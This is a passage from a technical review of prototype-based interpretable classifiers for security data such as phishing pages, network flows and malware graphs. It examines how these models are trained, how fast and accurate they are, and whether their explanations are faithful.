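Shreekumar and colleagues first choose the architecture, learning rate, batch size, embedding size and number of prototypes for accuracy. They then adjust the loss weights to improve fidelity and sparsity without losing much accuracy. They advise changing these weights together, since a strong sparsity loss can remove informative features or empty the masks. Their final sparsity weights range from 3.5 for PDF files to 15 for malware families and NSL-KDD, so the same values are unlikely to suit a new dataset.

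Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend nearly the opposite order for MEDIC. They start with many prototypes (for example, 64), a high sparsity weight and no diversity loss. They lower the sparsity weight until each mask selects a readable number of features, ideally fewer than five to seven, and then raise the diversity weight to push the prototypes apart. An automatic search chooses the remaining settings, including the number of prototypes.

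MEDIC's order gives builders a concrete target that they can check by counting mask entries. But starting without a diversity loss would be risky for XSEC, given what happened to the phishing network. A sensible compromise is to keep XSEC's dissimilarity loss on from the start and limit the number of features per mask before optimising accuracy.

### Replacing prototypes with real examples

Between its two training phases, ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto a real training patch, a step Elhadri and colleagues describe as part of the standard procedure.

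The same step would fit into XSEC. For each prototype pⱼ, a builder would apply the mask mⱼ to every training page of the prototype's class, encode the results and make the replacement

pⱼ ← the closest f(x ⊙ mⱼ) among these pages

Replacing the prototypes with their closest training pages takes fewer runs of the encoder than one training pass over the data. The builder would store each page with its prototype and then train the last layer as usual. An analyst could then read that the flagged page, with 118 characters and 4 subdomains, resembles a known phishing page with 121 characters and 4 subdomains. Looking up the closest page without replacing the prototype gives a similar display, but the score then measures similarity to a point that may not correspond to any page.

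Moving the prototypes can reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a limit for ProtoPNet, assuming that each prototype moves little compared with its distance from the image and that the last layer's weights are 1 and 0. The correct class's score then falls, and any other class's score rises, by at most

Δ = m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct verdict survives if its score leads by at least 2Δ. But the product in the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class Δ is at least 6.93, however small the movement. The guarantee therefore needs a lead of about 13.9, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9999% in a two-class task. Measuring accuracy before and after the replacement is much more informative.

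Experiments with images suggest that replacing the prototypes lowers accuracy. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which introduces an image classifier that activates a single prototype, reports that both ProtoPNet and its own network are more accurate without this step. Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect accuracy to fall, so they retrain MEDIC's last layer afterwards, but they report results only for the finished network. Its score (the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.689 on data from 312 cirrhosis patients, against 0.684 for XGBoost, and 0.737 on diabetes data, against 0.745 for XGBoost. MEDIC can therefore perform about as well as common classifiers on small medical tables, but these figures do not show how much the replacement itself lowers accuracy.

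MEDIC's published case study shows how prototypes can reveal a questionable comparison. The patient has an enlarged liver, but all five best-matching prototypes describe patients without one. The second-best has a similarity of 0.846, although the patient meets only one of its four conditions. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless list "no hepatomegaly" (no enlarged liver) among the signals behind the classification. A doctor who saw only feature scores would learn that liver size mattered and might assume the network had used it sensibly.

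MEDIC's design may contribute to such mismatches. It compares each prototype with every masked part of the patient's record and keeps the closest part, which may contain different features from the prototype. XSEC compares each prototype only with the features its own mask selects, so a page and its precedent would always show the same features. The values of those features could still differ, because an encoder can give similar embeddings to quite different inputs.

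The replacement can also show that a network has fewer distinct patterns than its settings allow. Karolczak and Stefanowski allowed up to 52 prototypes for cirrhosis and found 14 unique ones, though two are identical in their printed list. They see the low number as a sign that MEDIC avoids overfitting.

Replacing each learned prototype with the nearest real training example is worth trying for a security team because it takes little compute and can be undone. If accuracy stays nearly the same after retraining the last layer, analysts can compare new predictions with real cases. If accuracy falls sharply, the learned prototypes were probably far from any real example, and a higher weight on the clustering loss may help.

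### A new mask for every item

*ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2023), designed for biomedical tables with thousands of features and at most 197 patients, keeps every training item as a prototype. Its gating network creates a separate feature mask for each item. A penalty on the first layer's weights favours features useful across all patients, and a penalty on the number of selected features then keeps each item's mask small. To classify an item, ProtoGate compares its masked version with all masked training items and takes a majority vote among the K nearest.

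| | XSEC | MEDIC | ProtoGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | One per prototype, the same for all items | A shared set, the same for all items | A new one for each item |
| Prototypes | Learned vectors | Parts of real patient records | All masked training items |
| What the user sees | Feature scores | Ranges of values from similar records | The nearest training items |

On a toxicity dataset, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 92.34% to 87.44% without the penalty on the first layer, and to 70.27% without the penalty on each item's mask.

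Masks that change from item to item can give an explanation suited to an unusual alert, but they create a risk that Jiang and colleagues call co-adaptation. An earlier method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel contains little information about a digit, but a trained selector can encode the answer in its choice of pixel. The classifier learns this code, so the selected pixel does not explain the classification. ProtoGate prevents this by classifying with a nearest-neighbour vote, which has no trainable parameters and so cannot learn the code.

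XSEC trains its masks and encoder together, but it uses the same masks for every page, so the choice of features cannot reveal a page's class. The encoder can still adapt to poorly chosen features, and high accuracy would not rule this out. On one of Jiang and colleagues' synthetic datasets, where they knew which features determined the class, the most accurate method ranked only sixth of ten at selecting those features.

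ProtoGate's method also requires more comparisons for each alert. With the phishing data, it would compare a page with about 8,000 stored training pages, while XSEC compares it with 20 prototypes. Shreekumar and colleagues do not test ProtoGate or MEDIC, so it is unknown how the three networks compare on the same security data.

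## Prototype networks for packet sequences and program graphs

XSEC needs masks because the columns of a feature vector have no natural order. The packets of a network flow are ordered, so LEXNet, the traffic classifier by Fauvel and colleagues, can keep ProtoPNet's convolutions. A program can be represented as a graph that shows which blocks of code lead to which others. *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) compares parts of this graph with stored parts of known programs. These stored parts only explain a verdict that another network has already reached, whereas LEXNet's prototypes determine the class.

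### Comparing every patch with a prototype

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding between 128 and 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of as many numbers as one cell holds. The network measures the prototype's distance to each of the 49 cells, converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest.

Suppose the grid has three cells, each holding one number (0.2, 0.9 and 0.4), and the prototype is 0.8. The squared distances are 0.36, 0.01 and 0.16, which give similarities of 1.33, 4.62 and 1.98 (ignoring ε). The last layer receives only the highest similarity, 4.62. In an example by Chen and colleagues, who built ProtoPNet, the best-matching patch in a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 to the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head.

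The explanation is the position of the cell most similar to the prototype. ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest 5% of values.

Keeping the best match from any position makes sense only if a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A bird's head is still a head wherever it appears in a picture. In a network flow, one extra packet near the start shifts every later packet by one position without changing what the application is doing. In the phishing page's vector (118, 4, 1, 1, 2), however, the 4 is the number of subdomains. A 4 in the next column would be meaningless, because that column records whether the page's icon comes from another domain.

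### How LEXNet classifies a flow

LEXNet's input is a 20-by-2 grid containing the size and direction of each of a flow's first 20 packets. Encryption hides the packets' contents but not their size or direction. The convolutional layers turn this into another grid of the same shape, with 32 numbers per cell. LEXNet compares each prototype with all 40 cells, and the last layer turns the highest similarities into scores for 200 applications.

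Fauvel and colleagues, who work for Huawei, trained and tested it on 9.7 million flows from four customer networks in China, using half for each. The classes are applications, so the task is to identify which application produced a flow, not to detect attacks. A commercial tool labeled the flows by inspecting packet contents. The ten most common applications account for 43% of the flows and the hundred least common for about 7%.

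Each application starts with one prototype. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. Train the convolutional layers and the prototypes for 20 passes over the data, with the last layer's weights fixed. They start at 1 and −0.5, as in XSEC.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training flow of the same application.
3. Calculate how far each application's flows are, on average, from their closest prototype. If the 200 averages have heavier tails than a normal distribution, give some of the applications one more prototype.
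4. Adjust the last layer.

The description of step 3 is unclear about which applications receive the extra prototypes. The published algorithm selects those "in the 25-th percentile" of the distances, which, read literally, are the applications that their prototypes already represent best. But the stated aim is to capture the variety of flows within a class, which would call for the largest distances. Anyone implementing this step should check the released code first.

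LEXNet uses 340 prototypes, an average of 1.7 per application, and no application has more than five. The 20 most common applications, which produce about 60% of the flows, have one each. Explanations are therefore short. For one application with two prototypes, LEXNet highlights a packet of size 44 in position 2 and a "descending" packet, presumably one travelling towards the user, in position 8. Each prototype comes from a real flow, which a network engineer can look up.

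### Accuracy and speed

| Network | Accuracy | CPU time per flow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, original design | 90.4% | 34.6 µs |
| ResNet with lighter blocks | 89.7% | 20.3 µs |
| The same, explained by Grad-CAM | 89.7% | 278.6 µs |
| The same, explained by SHAP | 89.7% | about 68,000 µs |
| ProtoPNet with lighter blocks | 86.2% | 142.8 µs |
| LEXNet | 89.7% | 102.7 µs |

ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, was the most accurate ordinary network in the comparison. LEXNet was 0.7 points less accurate, and this loss came from making the network's blocks lighter rather than from the prototypes. When Fauvel and colleagues added their prototype layer to the original ResNet, accuracy stayed at 90.4%. LEXNet's advantage over ProtoPNet comes mostly from a penalty on large prototype values, which added 2.8 points. This penalty is easy to try when training other prototype networks.

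The results were similar on two other traffic datasets. LEXNet reached 97.2% on CESNET-TLS, which has 191 applications, compared with 94.1% for ProtoPNet. On MIRAGE, which has 40 applications, LEXNet reached 73.6% and ProtoPNet 71.4%. The CESNET-TLS result supports Fauvel and colleagues' claim that LEXNet can classify encrypted flows. Their own data are weaker evidence because the labelling tool has to read packet contents and, as they note, encryption is less common in China than in Western countries.

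Rare applications are harder to classify. Accuracy exceeds 75% for more than a third of the hundred least common ones, but these have little effect on overall accuracy.

LEXNet takes about five times as long per flow as the ResNet with the same lighter blocks. Fauvel and colleagues attribute around 80% of the extra time to the distance calculations. LEXNet is still 2.7 times as fast as running Grad-CAM on every flow, but few operators need an explanation for every flow. If an operator explained fewer than about 32% of flows, the ResNet with Grad-CAM would take less time overall. The case for LEXNet therefore depends mainly on whether its explanations are better than Grad-CAM's.

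### The comparison with Grad-CAM and SHAP

Fauvel and colleagues tested this by applying Grad-CAM and SHAP to LEXNet itself. For each training flow, they treated the cells that best matched its application's prototypes as the correct answer, then checked whether the post-hoc methods ranked those cells highly.

| | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many cells as the application has prototypes | 8.2% | 5.9% | 2.5% with one prototype, 5% with two |
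| Ten cells out of 40 | 38.9% | 27.4% | 25% |

The last column follows from the grid size, if the score counts each prototype's cell separately. With ten guesses, SHAP found the prototype cells hardly better than chance, and Grad-CAM did only moderately better. Fauvel and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation requires a self-explainable network.

The conclusion follows only if the highlighted cell shows which packet the network used. Like ProtoPNet, LEXNet bases its classification only on prototype similarities. According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable partly because its prototypes also reflect meaningful parts of the data. This is less clear for LEXNet, because a cell in the final grid is not the same as a packet in the input.

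### How many packets one cell depends on

A 3 × 3 convolution calculates each output cell from the input cell at the same position and its immediate neighbours. A second convolution does the same with the results, so its cells depend on packets up to two places away. The input region that can affect a cell is its receptive field, and it grows with every layer.

LEXNet's receptive field follows from its published layers. The network starts with one 3 × 3 convolution. Four blocks follow, each with two more, and the first and third blocks also have a 3 × 3 linear operation between their two convolutions. The published parameter counts for these layers match kernels of this size throughout. On the longest route, a cell can therefore depend on packets up to

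1 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11

places away in either direction. Without the extra linear operations it would be 9.

| Position of the highlighted cell | Packets that can affect it | Number of packets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 to 13 | 13 |
| 8 | 1 to 19 | 19 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 to 20 | 20 |

On average, each position can draw on information from 16.4 of the 20 packets, or 82%. It also mixes size and direction, because the grid is only two columns wide and the first convolution covers both. When LEXNet highlights the direction of packet 8, the match may therefore reflect the sizes and directions of the first 19 packets.

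These numbers show which packets can affect a cell, but not how strongly. Nearby packets tend to have more influence because many more chains of kernel weights connect them to the cell. Along the packet axis, one chain connects a cell to a packet 11 places away, while 25,653 connect it to the packet in its own position. If all weights were equal, packets within three places would account for about 80% of the total influence, and the cell's own packet for about 14%. The blocks' shortcuts, which pass data on without convolution, would raise the own packet's share. Training can shift influence toward nearer or more distant packets.

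The explanations suggest that the wider context matters. Fauvel and colleagues give another application's signature as a packet of size 1,480 in position 8 and a descending packet in position 9. If the sizes are in bytes, 1,480 is close to the most that an ordinary packet carries, so downloads by many applications would fit this description. A network could hardly pick out one application among 200 from those two values alone. The 32 numbers in each cell probably also encode what happened around these packets.

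The same objection applies to the image networks. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in most previously tested designs, every cell depends on the entire picture, although the explanation shows a box around a small part of it. The smallest average receptive field they mention, for VGG19, is about 70% of the picture. They also criticise enlarging the similarity grid, because a cell in the corner of the grid need not correspond to the same corner of the picture. LEXNet avoids this second problem by keeping its grid at 20 by 2 throughout, so the highlighted packet at least lies at the centre of the region that affects the cell.

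A low score for SHAP therefore has two possible causes. SHAP may have ranked the packets badly, or it may have correctly identified packets outside the highlighted cell that influenced the verdict. In the one flow that Fauvel and colleagues show, LEXNet highlights the direction of packet 8, SHAP that of packet 2 and Grad-CAM that of packet 19. Packets 2 and 19 are both among the 19 packets that can affect the highlighted cell. The test measures how well the methods agree with LEXNet's own explanation, and it would give the same result if that explanation were the wrong one.

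The receptive field is a weaker explanation for Grad-CAM's low score. Grad-CAM typically works on the last convolutional layer, where its cells would be the same ones that LEXNet compares with the prototypes. Fauvel and colleagues do not say which layer they used, but if it was the last one, the receptive field cannot explain why the two methods select different cells. A more likely reason is that Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, while a prototype's similarity comes from a single position.

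A direct check would be to alter every packet except the highlighted one and measure how much the similarity changes. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) defines such a measure for images, and it would work equally well for flows.

Designers of networks like LEXNet can also limit the problem by restricting the receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet so that each prototype corresponds to a small part of the picture, and they report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks. For flows, replacing most of the 3 × 3 kernels with 1 × 1 kernels would have the same effect but might reduce accuracy. XSEC avoids the problem because its masks remove features before the encoder can mix them. The simplest remedy for an existing LEXNet is to show the whole range, such as "packets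 1 to 13, centred on packet 2". This is less impressive than showing a single packet, but the network's structure supports it.

### Matching parts of a program's graph

Shokouhinejad and colleagues classify programs using control flow graphs, in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge leads to a block that can run next. They encode every instruction as 438 bits and train a separate network to compress this information into 64 numbers per node. A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers three times using those of its neighbours, and combines the results to classify the whole program.

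The prototypes come afterwards. Shokouhinejad and colleagues build a library of them from the training programs that the network classified correctly:

1. Apply a post-hoc method, such as Integrated Gradients, to score the edges of the program's graph.
2. Start with the highest-scoring edge and keep adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the part selected so far, until the part reaches a set size.
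3. Give this part alone to the network. If the label is the same as for the whole program, store the part as a malicious or harmless pattern.

When the network flags a new program, the VF2 algorithm searches the program's graph for the stored patterns. All of a pattern's edges must be present. The stricter setting also requires identical node features. The looser one accepts nodes whose features, each a list of 64 numbers, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, which allows for small differences in the code.

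Each node then gets a score that counts matches:

| Malicious patterns that include the node | Harmless patterns that include the node | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 3 | 5 | +3 |
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of +3 means the block of code belongs to three stored malicious patterns. The score depends on how many patterns are stored and does not measure how much the block contributed to the verdict. If the training data contained twice as many variants of the same malware, the score could double even though the program and the basis for the network's verdict were unchanged.

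Malicious matches also override harmless ones. Shokouhinejad and colleagues chose this rule as a precaution, but it hides the harmless matches from the analyst. A block that occurs in three malicious and five harmless patterns may be routine code that many programs share, which an analyst would want to discount. Showing both counts would make that possible.

The patterns are "known behaviour" only in a limited sense, because no analyst has identified what any of them does, such as encrypting a victim's files. The check in step 3 shows only that the network gives a fragment the same label as the whole program. Fragments are unusual inputs for a network trained on complete programs, and if it happened to label most small graphs harmless, nearly every harmless pattern would pass the check.

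The prototypes take no part in the decision, so emptying the library would not change any verdict, whereas removing one of LEXNet's prototypes would change the class scores. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) also describes matching as a step that follows classification and applies only to programs the network has flagged. The method is therefore post-hoc, and it inherits any errors of the post-hoc method that selected the patterns. When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they warned that prototypes found by analysing a trained network play no role in its calculations, so explanations based on them are not always faithful.

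The matches have one advantage over LEXNet's: each refers to exactly the code it highlights. This is because the search uses the 64 numbers that describe a block's own instructions, before the graph network mixes in information from neighbouring blocks. An analyst can therefore compare the two pieces of code side by side.

The evidence for the method is a small experiment on 115 malicious programs from BODMAS and a second collection, and 320 harmless ones from a third, with 20% of each held back for testing. Shokouhinejad and colleagues report a "training accuracy" of 91.95% for two types of graph network and 93.10% for the third, GraphSAGE. Labelling every program harmless would give 73.6%. They report no separate test accuracy and no false positive rate. The two percentages match 80 and 81 of the 87 test programs, so they may be mislabelled test results, but 320 and 324 of the 348 training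 programs would give the same percentages.

With strict matching, the best configuration found stored patterns in 16 of the 23 malicious test programs. With the same settings, GraphSAGE found them in 15 and the remaining network type in 12. At least 7 malicious programs therefore got no explanation from the library, either because nothing matched or because the network had not flagged them. Strict matching linked none of the 23 to a harmless pattern. Looser matching produced matches with both malicious and harmless patterns, and in the published example some blocks matched both.

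All of the reported matches are for malware. The same search would also run on harmless programs that the network flags by mistake, which are the cases where an analyst most needs help. The explanation would expose the false alarm if the program's graph matched only harmless patterns, but it would make the mistake more convincing if the graph matched malicious ones. Shokouhinejad and colleagues do not report which of these happens. They also do not remove the matched blocks from a flagged program and classify it again, which would show whether the network relied on those blocks.

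## Testing whether an explanation follows the model

If an explanation is right, changing its top-ranked features should affect the verdict more than changing the others. Shreekumar and colleagues use this idea in three tests of XSEC and its competitors. The tests show that XSEC's lists often contain enough of an item's features to preserve its verdict. However, the tests probably compare explanations of different networks, and they rely on altered items that may be invalid.

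### Three ways to alter an item

Each test takes the highest-ranked features from an explanation and changes the item in a different way:

- The keep test leaves these features alone and randomises all the others. The verdict should stay the same.
- The transplant test copies these features into an item from another class. The classifier should now assign that item to the class of the original.
- The removal test randomises only these features. The verdict should change.

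Shreekumar and colleagues call the keep, transplant and removal tests the synthetic, feature augmentation and feature deduction tests, respectively. They score all three by the positive classification rate, which is the share of altered items that receive the original item's predicted class. "Positive" here means that the classes match, not that the item is malicious. A high rate is good in the keep and transplant tests, and a low rate is good in the removal test.

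Suppose a classifier flags a page whenever its URL is longer than 100 characters and its form submits to another domain. It flags the example page (118, 4, 1, 1, 2). The transplant test uses the harmless page (60, 1, 0, 0, 1). If 20% of pages have such long URLs and 30% have such forms, and the test draws each value independently, the scores are:

| Test | Explanation lists URL length and form | Explanation lists subdomains and input fields |
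|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100% | 6% |
| Transplant | 100% | 0% |
| Removal | 6% | 100% |

The correct explanation does well in all three tests and the wrong one does badly. The results are less clear for an incomplete explanation. If the explanation lists only the form, the page stays flagged in 20% of the draws in the keep test, because the random URL is rarely long enough. In the removal test, the page stays flagged in 30% of the draws, which is a fairly good score.

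The opposite happens with a classifier that flags any page whose form or icon points to another domain. Keeping the form alone always preserves the verdict on the example page, but randomising it never changes the verdict, because the icon still points to another domain. An explanation can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other, since the keep test measures whether the listed features are sufficient for the verdict and the removal test measures whether the verdict needs them.

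### XSEC's results

| Test | Where XSEC did best | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | PDF malware, network intrusion, NSL-KDD | Comparable to the other methods |
| Transplant | Network intrusion | Competitive |
| Removal | Nowhere | Comparable, with occlusion in the lead |

Shreekumar and colleagues add that XSEC consistently outperforms LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, ProtoPNet and a transformer whose attention weights serve as its explanation. They plot fidelity against the number of selected features but give no table of scores, so "comparable" and "competitive" have no exact meaning.

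XSEC's design helps it in the keep test. If the masks are binary and the test keeps every feature in the three selected masks, the similarities to those three prototypes cannot change. In the earlier four-feature example, keeping links, URL length and form fields preserves both phishing similarities, 2.40 and 1.10. Randomising the domain's age can change only the similarities to the harmless prototypes, so the verdict stays the same unless the random age fits those prototypes very well. This is a strength, because the listed features are nearly sufficient for the verdict.

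The removal test is harder for XSEC to pass because its list leaves out the evidence against other classes. Suppose randomising the three listed features lowers both phishing similarities to 0.41, while the harmless similarities stay at 0.22 and 0.41. With the starting weights, the model still classifies the page as phishing, with a probability of 57%. The page's young domain keeps it far from the harmless prototypes, but the test does not randomise domain age because it is not on the list. The score also counts only changes of label, so a fall from 99% to 57% counts as no change.

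Occlusion's lead in this test is unsurprising, because it ranks features by how much the model's output changes when each one is replaced, which is almost the same as running the removal test on a single feature.

Two simple controls would make the scores easier to interpret. The first is a random ranking, which the baselines do not include. The second is to test each item with the explanation of a different item that got the same verdict. XSEC has a limited number of masks, so its explanations may describe the class more than the item. If the swapped explanations scored almost as well as the originals, high fidelity would be weak evidence that an explanation is specific to its alert. This second control matters most for network intrusion, where a single feature, the minimum time to live, already separates many benign flows from attacks.

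### Shorter explanations are easy to produce

To measure sparsity, Shreekumar and colleagues scale the size of each feature's importance to between 0 and 1 and plot how much of the distribution lies near 0. They then report the area under this curve. If the curve gives the share of features at or below each score, then

area = 1 − average scaled importance

A higher area therefore means a sparser explanation.

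| Task | XSEC | LEMNA | SHAP | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 0.909 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.841 | 0.785 |
| Phishing | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.704 |
| Network intrusion | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.796 | 0.741 |
| Malware families | 0.849 | – | 0.912 | 0.956 | 0.813 | 0.761 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.798 | – | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.911 | 0.809 |

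SHAP and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a second gradient method to score single features, give sparser explanations than XSEC on all five tasks. LEMNA's are also sparser on all three tasks for which it has a score. For PDF files, XSEC's average importance over 135 features is 0.091, the same as if about 12 features had the full score and the rest had zero, compared with about 4 for LEMNA. XSEC's scores are less concentrated partly because all features in a mask receive the same credit.

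Shreekumar and colleagues reply that a sparse explanation is useless if it does not reflect the model's decision, and that the sparser methods generally have lower fidelity. The principle is correct, since the routine that always returns "URL length" would score 0.974 for sparsity on the phishing data, more than any real method. A developer can also shorten any list by showing only its first five entries. XSEC's moderate sparsity is therefore a small disadvantage if its advantage in fidelity is real.

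### Which network did the other methods explain?

A fair comparison would give every post-hoc method the trained XSEC network and test all the explanations on that network. Shreekumar and colleagues do not say that they did this, and in their section on fidelity they do not name a target network for LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, occlusion or the gradient methods.

Other parts of the paper suggest that the methods explained different networks. In a case study of two flows, LIME and SHAP explain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that Shreekumar and colleagues trained separately. Guided Grad-CAM normally needs a convolutional layer, and none of XSEC's published encoders has one. ProtoPNet and the transformer supply their own explanations, so they are necessarily separate networks. The fidelity tests therefore probably also compared XSEC's explanations of itself with other methods'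 explanations of other networks. The released code should show which network each method received.

If so, the scores depend on the network's behaviour as well as the quality of the explanation. Suppose one network uses three features and another uses 20, and both have perfect explanations. When the keep test preserves only three features, the first network never changes its verdict, but the second often will. The first explanation therefore scores higher, although neither contains a mistake. Such a difference is plausible here because XSEC's training penalises large masks and an ordinary network's does not.

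The case study has the same problem. XSEC ranks the minimum time to live among its top three features for both flows. For the MLP, LIME ranks it 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranks it 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues consider XSEC's higher ranking better because the feature separates the classes in this dataset. But LIME and SHAP may have correctly shown that the MLP relied more on other features.

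The tuning may also favour XSEC. Shreekumar and colleagues select its final version by accuracy, fidelity and sparsity on validation data, whereas they describe the competing networks only as tuned neural baselines. This is a sensible way to develop a network, but it gives XSEC an advantage when the networks are compared on fidelity.

Anyone with a trained XSEC network can run the missing experiment by applying occlusion, SHAP and LIME to it and putting the resulting rankings through the three tests alongside XSEC's own list. Fauvel and colleagues applied post-hoc methods to LEXNet, but scored them by their agreement with LEXNet's prototypes. If occlusion described XSEC better than its built-in scores did, an analyst could still use the network but would have reason to replace its explanations.

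### Invalid inputs in the tests themselves

Randomising features can produce impossible inputs, as LIME does when it generates neighbours, and these inputs can affect the score. For example, classifiers A and B from the section on LIME both flag TCP flows with a reset and agree on every flow that can occur, but only B flags the invalid UDP flow with a reset.

Suppose an explanation of a flagged flow lists only the reset. The keep test preserves the reset and draws the protocol at random. If 40% of flows are UDP, A's verdict changes in 40% of the draws and B's in none. The explanation therefore scores 60% for A and 100% for B, although both classifiers give the same verdict on every real flow.

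El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that their valid-query theorem also covers such scores, as long as both the test and the explanation method send only rule-valid queries.

The experiments show how much the choice of queries can matter. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance of features and the effect of replacing top-ranked features with their means. A negative value means that replacing features with higher importance tended to have less effect. The experiments compared standard LIME with the protocol-aware version for three types of classifier on four datasets. The sign of LIME's score changed in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with a neural network. For the neural networks, the average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07. The ranking of the other methods also changed, with DeepLIFT overtaking Integrated Gradients.

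The comparison does not show that valid neighbours make LIME less faithful, because it does not isolate the effect of the repair. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also repaired the explainers' queries but not the queries used in the test itself. The test replaces a feature with its mean, which can break a rule, and they leave measuring how often this happens to future work. The sign changes do show that a single fidelity score can support opposite conclusions depending on the explainer's setup.

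XSEC's tests probably produce many invalid inputs. If the keep test preserves 5 of the 39 features of a network flow, it randomises the other 34, including packet counts, byte counts and flags that have to be consistent with each other. The transplant test could copy TCP flags from an attack into a harmless UDP flow. Shreekumar and colleagues do not report how they draw the random values or how many altered items break protocol rules. When the explanation lists few features, the keep test, where XSEC does best, changes more features than the other tests do.

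One remedy is to draw the replacements from real flows that share the values the test keeps. In the example, every real flow with a reset uses TCP, so the explanation would score 100% for both A and B. But this method works poorly with redundant features. If a feature has an exact copy, every replacement restores the original value, and the removal test can never change the verdict. ROAR, another test that El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite, removes the features and retrains the classifier. This avoids giving the classifier unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained classifier is no longer the one being explained.

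A developer should at least count the altered items that break known rules and report scores separately for the items that break none. If XSEC still leads on these valid items, invalid inputs cannot explain its lead.

### Close in the embedding, different in the input

The three tests apply to lists of features. A prototype network's explanation also implies that the input resembles its best-matching prototypes. This needs a separate test because the network measures resemblance between embeddings, whereas a person judges it from the picture, page or flow.

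For images, Huang, Xue and colleagues measured whether a prototype stands for the same thing each time (*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, 2022). They used bird photographs in which people had marked 15 kinds of body part. For each prototype, they drew a box around the best-matching place in every test image of its class and noted which parts were inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part appeared in at least 80% of the boxes.

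In ProtoPNet, only 15.1% to 31.6% of the prototypes were consistent, depending on the encoder. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others. A user who saw the wing next to the prototype's own training image might believe that the network had recognised a wing, but a different picture would show that the prototype did not represent a wing.

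These figures describe an early design, and Huang and colleagues improved on them in the same work. They trained the deep layers to preserve the spatial relationships in earlier layers, and they let each prototype add evidence only to its own class. With these changes, 56.5% to 72.0% of the prototypes were consistent. Accuracy was higher than ProtoPNet's with every encoder, so better prototypes need not reduce accuracy.

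Huang and colleagues' second change also keeps the weight between each prototype and its own class positive. They made this change after finding that adjusting ProtoPNet's last layer turns some of these weights negative. XSEC's second training phase also allows these weights to become negative.

Later work has tried to fix the networks and to display their prototypes better. Schlinge and colleagues review several of these attempts, including a method by Saralajew and colleagues that certifies how far an input can change before a nearest-prototype classifier's prediction changes. Ma and colleagues show several training images for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what the images have in common. Schlinge and colleagues still judge that part-prototype models are not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions, because users find it hard to predict the model's output from its explanation.

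XSEC has no picture in which to misplace a box, but its encoder can still give similar embeddings to pages with quite different values. The limit that Shreekumar and colleagues put on the encoder does not prevent this:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖

Here a and b are two masked inputs, and L is a constant. The inequality ensures that similar inputs have similar embeddings. To claim that a page resembles a prototype, we would need the converse, that similar embeddings come from similar inputs.

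For example, an encoder that returns the absolute value of the standardised URL length satisfies the inequality with L = 1. If URLs have a mean length of 70 characters and a standard deviation of 32, the encoder maps both a 118-character URL and a 22-character URL to 1.5. Both would match the same prototype equally well, and XSEC would list URL length as important for both.

A developer can check for this by comparing pairs of pages. For each prototype, they would measure the distance between the pages' embeddings and the distance between their selected feature values, then see whether the two distances rise together. If they do not, it is safer to tell the analyst that the network treated the pages as similar than to say that the pages are similar.

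### Showing a real example that the network never used

Many prototype networks for text display the training example nearest to a learned prototype. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unfaithful because the network compares the input with the prototype, never with the example. In the two designs they measured, ProtoTex and proto-lm, every prototype was some distance from the example shown in its place. They also object to ranking prototypes by similarity alone, as XSEC does, because this omits the last layer's weights.

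Their method, Faithful Alignment, makes two changes:

- It ranks each prototype by its similarity multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, and it requires all the weights in the last layer to be positive.
- After training, it replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest training text, as ProtoPNet does with image patches.

They describe the loss in accuracy as minor, but the change varied widely between designs. On average, accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for a third design, ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTex. With one encoder, ProtoTex fell from 66.7% to 53.0% on a two-class task, where guessing would give about 50%. Even a faithful explanation of such a network can be of little use.

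The repair also covers only the final steps of the calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that encodes the text still limits interpretability. An analyst could learn which known example the network used for comparison but not which words made the two encodings similar. XSEC's masks do help narrow down which features made the encodings similar when the input is a feature vector.

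### Ordinary networks as prototype networks

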